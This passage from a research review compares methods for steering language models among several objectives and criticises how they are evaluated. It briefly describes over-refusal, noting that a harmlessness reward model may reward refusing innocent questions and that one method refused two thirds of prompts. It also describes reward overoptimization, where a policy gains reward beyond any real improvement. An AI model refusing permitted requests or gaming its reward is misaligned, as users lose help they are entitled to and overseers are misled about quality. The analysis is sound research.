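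These results suggest that plain prompting is a weak way to set a precise balance, at least for the models of early 2025. They are also a harder standard for trained methods than the untrained LLaMA-2 model that Lee and colleagues used to test MAESTRO on new goals. However, the test may be stricter than most users. Someone who asks for a more difficult text may not mind if it also becomes more formal, and someone who asks a question has no original text whose other qualities the answer must preserve.

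## How the cases compare, and who did the judging

The table compares ten research methods. The objectives column gives the number of goals that the main tests balanced at once.

| Method | Models trained | Models run per answer | User supplies | Main base model | Objectives | Who or what scored the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Grained RLHF | One per balance | 1 | Nothing | T5-large | 3 | Training reward models, people |
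| Safe RLHF | 1, in three rounds | 1 | Nothing | Alpaca-7B | 2 | People, GPT-4 |
| Rewarded Soups | One per objective | 1 | Weights | LLaMA-7B | 2 | Reward models |
| Personalized Soups | 6 | 1 | Three choices in words | Tulu-7B | 3 | GPT-4, people |
| Multi-objective decoding (MOD) | One per objective | One per objective | Weights | LLaMA-2 7B | 2–3 | Reward models |
| Evolutionary Soups | One per objective, plus gating networks | 1, with every adapter | Weights | LLaMA-2-7B | 2–3 | Training reward models, a language model on one task |
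| CLP | 1 | 1 | Weights | T5, up to 770 million parameters | 2–3 | Reward models, Gemini |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1 | 1 | Weights, turned into target scores | LLaMA-2 7B | 2–3 | Reward models |
| MAESTRO | 1 | 1 | Percentages in the prompt | LLaMA-2-7B | 2–3 | Reward models, some not used in training |
| PALM | Up to 13, keeping 3 to 5 | 1 | Weights | Qwen2.5-3B | 2–4 | Reward models, a length formula |

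People judged the answers in only three of these studies, and in two of them the user can't adjust the balance between goals. In the third, Personalized Soups, the human judges and GPT-4 disagreed about which method was best. *UC-MOA* (2025), which also adapts LLaMA 2 7B to users' preferences, is unusual in using a user study as its main evidence. Human judging of adjustable methods is probably rare because of its cost. A fixed model has one behaviour to judge, but testing five adjustable methods at 11 settings on 200 prompts produces 11,000 answers.

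The base models are also small, with no more than about 7 billion parameters, so the table gives little evidence of how these methods would work on the much larger models behind current chatbots.

### The same few reward models

Many of these papers use the same scoring models as well as the same data. Lee and colleagues scored helpfulness and harmlessness with two public reward models built on GPT-2 large, a 2019 OpenAI model about a ninth the size of the policies being scored. They scored humour with a classifier that labels text as humorous or not. Xu and colleagues reused the test procedure of Rewards-in-Context, including its dialogue and Reddit datasets. Shared tests make papers easier to compare, but the same flaws can go unnoticed in several of them.

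Training makes a reward model's errors matter more. Suppose its score is the true quality of an answer plus an unrelated error, and each has a standard deviation of 1. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers raises the score by about 2.5 points on average but true quality by only 1.25. The rest of the gain is error, because an answer the reward model overrates is more likely to win. Reinforcement learning optimizes the score much harder than this, so a policy can keep gaining reward long after people stop noticing any improvement.

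Scoring with a second reward model whose errors were unrelated would correctly show a gain of 1.25. If the second model had been trained on the same data, it would probably share some of the first model's errors, and the measured gain would fall between 1.25 and the first model's figure. Lee and colleagues' rescoring with new reward models is therefore better evidence than another table of training rewards. MAESTRO's gains held up under that rescoring, but those of Rewards-in-Context did not.

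Few papers make such a check. In *MINT* (2026), one frozen Llama-3.1-8B model both picks the training examples and grades the result. This applies the same standard to all the policies but cannot reveal the judge's mistakes. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) had a similar problem in mathematics, where models from one family labelled the training data and judged how engaging the solutions were. A separate comparison by GPT-4o of solutions to 500 problems before and after alignment confirmed the gains. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that Evolutionary Soups trains on the same rewards that measure its success. They found that a language model's verdicts on the safety-critical questions agreed closely with those rewards, but left a full human evaluation to future work.

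### What a wide front measures

A method's front is wide only if the reward models disagree. Lee and colleagues measured this disagreement by taking answers from a model trained for neither objective and counting how often two reward models ranked a pair of answers in the same order. Unrelated scores would agree half the time.

| Objectives | Data | Pairs ordered the same way | Rank correlation |
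|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | BeaverTails | 26.1% | −0.657 |
| Humour and helpfulness | BeaverTails | 35.6% | −0.431 |
| Summary quality and faithfulness | Reddit TL;DR | 43.6% | −0.191 |
| Summary quality (a different reward model) and faithfulness | Reddit TL;DR | 43.8% | −0.185 |

The strong conflict in the top row may come from a flawed reward model rather than from the goals themselves. If the harmlessness model rewards refusing innocent questions, it will conflict with helpfulness even where a good answer could satisfy both goals. A better reward model would then narrow the front and leave an adjustable method with fewer trade-offs to adjust.

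The bottom row shows the opposite case. MAESTRO gave nearly identical summaries at every setting, and even separately trained models spread out only slightly. When two goals are almost independent, one policy can do well on both, so the user has little to choose between. Hypervolume doesn't measure how much choice the user has. A single policy scoring 0.9 on both goals offers none, yet its hypervolume is 0.81, well above the 0.5475 of policies A, B and C in the earlier example. Kong and colleagues also found that most methods' fronts for summaries lay close together, so rankings on summaries are probably weaker evidence about control than rankings on dialogues.

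### Swiss-Knife: a test against plain sampling

Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026), in *Swiss-Knife*, compared their own decoding method with several rivals, including the plain model. Swiss-Knife keeps a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model frozen. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, proposes seven candidates for the next step of the answer, and three adapters, one each for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, score them. Adapter k gives a candidate c the score

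μ_k(c) = (β/L) · Σ [ log π_k(token) − log π_B(token) ]

where L is the candidate's length in tokens, π_k is the large model with the adapter, π_B is the same model without it, and β is a constant. A candidate scores well if the adapter makes its tokens more likely.

Swiss-Knife then rescales each adapter's scores within the group of seven, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, and adds the adapters' scores together using the user's weights. It compares the candidates in pairs over five rounds, as in a chess tournament. A candidate's chance of winning depends on the difference in combined score, with less certain scores counting for less, and on the probability the small model assigned to each candidate. The system then draws the next step at random, favouring the strongest candidates. This procedure changes its choices gradually as the scores change, whereas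 always taking the top score would let a tiny error decide between two nearly equal candidates.

The rescaling was essential. The harmlessness scores varied about six times as much as the honesty scores, so with equal weights and no rescaling, honesty would have had only about 9% of the influence. When Karmakar and colleagues turned off all rescaling, the average honesty score fell from 0.66 to 0.41 and quality from 0.79 to 0.60, while safety hardly changed. The uncertainty estimates contributed less. Shuffling them among the candidates made no clear difference, so they evidently did not identify which scores were wrong.

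The main test used 120 prompts at each of seven weight settings, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model graded the answers. The balanced score is the harmonic mean of quality, safety and honesty, which falls sharply if any of the three is low. The competing methods included ARGS, which adds a reward to the score of each possible next token, and best-of-seven sampling, which generates seven answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. The column for the user's weights was recalculated from the published figures by applying each setting's weights to quality, honesty and safety, then averaging the seven results.

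| Method | Quality | Safety | Honesty | Balanced score | Score with the user's weights | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss-Knife | **0.800** | 0.964 | **0.677** | **0.797** | **0.814** | 2.1 |
| Plain model | 0.696 | 0.975 | 0.651 | 0.750 | 0.774 | **24.5** |
| Best of seven | 0.674 | 0.977 | 0.651 | 0.742 | 0.766 | – |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.650 | 0.964 | 0.602 | 0.708 | 0.772 | – |
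| ARGS | 0.607 | 0.972 | 0.586 | 0.685 | 0.726 | 4.1 |
| MOD | 0.348 | **0.991** | 0.410 | 0.474 | 0.585 | 8.1 |

The plain model came second on the balanced score, ahead of every established method for steering it. Best-of-seven sampling did no better than taking the first answer, so the reward used to choose among the seven answers evidently did not match the judge's assessments.

Rewarded Soups scores low partly because the balanced score counts all three goals equally, even when the user asks for only one. This penalises a method for following an extreme setting. With all the weight on harmlessness, Rewarded Soups reached a safety score of 0.998 but a quality score of only 0.408. With equal weights, its balanced score was 0.763, slightly above the plain model's 0.753. When the methods are scored by the user's own weights, Rewarded Soups roughly ties with the plain model and overtakes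 best-of-seven sampling, but Swiss-Knife still leads.

But Swiss-Knife hardly responds to the weights. Its honesty score was 0.649 when honesty had all the weight and 0.694 at two settings where it had half or none. Karmakar and colleagues report a correlation of 0.21 between requested weights and results, which could be due to chance. The method seems to produce one good compromise whatever weights the user chooses.

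Karmakar and colleagues describe the rivals as matched for compute because the methods used seven samples, but the compute used was far from equal. In the time Swiss-Knife takes to write one answer, the plain model could write more than eleven. They also tuned Swiss-Knife's settings by a search on each objective, while the rivals ran on published defaults. Swiss-Knife's text comes from the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, whereas the plain model in the table has 7 billion parameters. The comparison does not include the smaller model on its own, so some of the gain may reflect that model's style.

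The judge's helpfulness scores were unreliable. When it graded the same answers twice, its harmfulness scores correlated at 0.98, but its helpfulness scores correlated at only 0.27 and changed by 0.167 on average. Averaging over 840 answers smooths out much of this noise but does not correct any consistent bias. All the grades came from one model in the same family as the models under test.

### Where the rankings agree and clash

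Karmakar and colleagues included their own method in their comparison, as did the researchers behind every earlier head-to-head comparison of these methods, so neutral comparisons are hard to find. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) noted that no benchmark existed for models that adjust to different values, and adapted two datasets in which people had labelled several responses to each question. These labels avoid the need for a reward model, but they cover only existing responses, not the new ones that a model writes.

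The next best evidence is a paper's ranking of methods other than its own. Lee and colleagues made such a comparison and confirmed Bone Soups' original finding that it does better than Rewarded Soups. Across papers, training on intermediate balances helps at those balances, while experts trained for a single goal remain hard to beat at the extremes.

MOD's ranking is less settled. It ranked above Rewarded Soups in both the PARM and UniARM papers, but Kong and colleagues found Rewarded Soups the strongest of the existing adjustable methods on safety-critical questions, and MOD came last by a wide margin in Swiss-Knife's tests. The Swiss-Knife result looks like a fault in the set-up. With all the weight on helpfulness, MOD and Rewarded Soups both reduce to the helpfulness expert, so with the same experts they should give the same answers apart from chance. Yet at that setting MOD's quality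 score was 0.363 and Rewarded Soups' was 0.714. MOD also refused two thirds of all prompts.

Papers also disagree on whether Rewards-in-Context or Rewarded Soups is better. Lee and colleagues found Rewarded Soups better on both pairs of dialogue goals. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found the reverse in *Preference Orchestrator*, which presents a method that predicts suitable weights from the prompt. With equal weights on the two goals, Rewards-in-Context scored 0.34 on harmlessness and 2.00 on helpfulness, while Rewarded Soups scored −0.11 and 0.93. Agnihotri described Rewards-in-Context as the better of the two and left Rewarded Soups out of the methods compared with MOPO.

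The two tests use different prompts, and Liu and colleagues' figures cover a single setting while Lee and colleagues' cover the whole front. Weak baselines are another possible reason. In Liu and colleagues' tables, the separately trained model has the same scores for two objectives as for three, which suggests that they used one model for both. That model probably had too little training, because it lost clearly to Rewards-in-Context on summaries even though it was trained with reinforcement learning for the balance being tested.

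Tuning can change a ranking as well. Lee and colleagues found that Bone Soups' front collapsed at the setting its original paper recommended, with 60% of each expert's reward assigned to one goal, so they used 70%. They also repeated their comparison with Bone Soups at three learning rates. The fronts moved each time, but MAESTRO stayed ahead.

A comparison may be unfair even when the methods use identical settings. Each expert in a soup trains on one reward at full strength, while a conditioned policy with two goals gives each an average weight of one half. To the extent that the policy ignores the weights, the same KL penalty therefore restrains it twice as strongly. Lee and colleagues got better fronts from MAESTRO by lowering the penalty, but this also let the model move further from its starting point.

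Hypervolumes from different papers are not comparable. Lee and colleagues place the reference point just below the worst score that any method in the comparison received, so adding a worse-scoring method raises the hypervolume of all the others. Kong and colleagues instead use a fixed reference point on rescaled rewards.

### From three objectives to many

Most of these studies test only two to four objectives. Li and colleagues tested HoE on 14, but spread them over seven tasks. Each new objective needs a reliable scorer and makes the possible trade-offs harder to test thoroughly. Lee and colleagues checked 11 settings for two objectives but only 13 for three, where equally fine steps would have needed 66. Evolutionary Soups has the same problem in training, where Kong and colleagues warn that a population of fixed size may be too sparse to cover the trade-offs among many goals.

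Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks a more basic question: how much communication would people and AI systems need to agree about many objectives? In the model, N agents exchange messages about M objectives, each with at most D possible states of its task. They must end up within ε of each other's estimate for every objective, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For ideal reasoners with unlimited computing power, the number of messages needed is at most of the order of

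M·N²·D + M³·N⁷ / (ε²δ²)

Going from two objectives to ten multiplies the left-hand term by 5 and the right-hand term by 125. That growth is manageable, but the number of states is usually a greater obstacle, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token texts. Nayebi finds further slowdowns, exponential in the numbers of states, agents and objectives, when computing power is limited and messages are noisy.

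These results concern agreement on what each objective is worth in a given situation, not how to trade one objective against another, so they do not directly limit the size of a policy library. But they suggest that adding ever more values to a list is a poor plan unless many of them can be left out or merged.

Users could have to set far fewer weights than the number of values a system accounts for, because they need an adjustable balance mainly where scores conflict. If two scores nearly always rise together, one can stand in for both, and if they are nearly independent, a single policy may satisfy both. PALM's test on 19 rewards, with a library built for only four of them, gives this idea some support.

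Evidence from inside models is less encouraging for merging. In *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads, small components of a language model, whose activity distinguishes good from bad answers on six qualities: harmlessness, honesty, helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Across models from three families, most pairs of qualities were only weakly correlated in the heads that carried them. There was still some overlap, and suppressing the heads for harmlessness, honesty or helpfulness also affected the other two. Verbosity was detectable in many heads, but suppressing the most informative 15% hardly changed it, so a model may have no small, separate part that controls the length of its answers.
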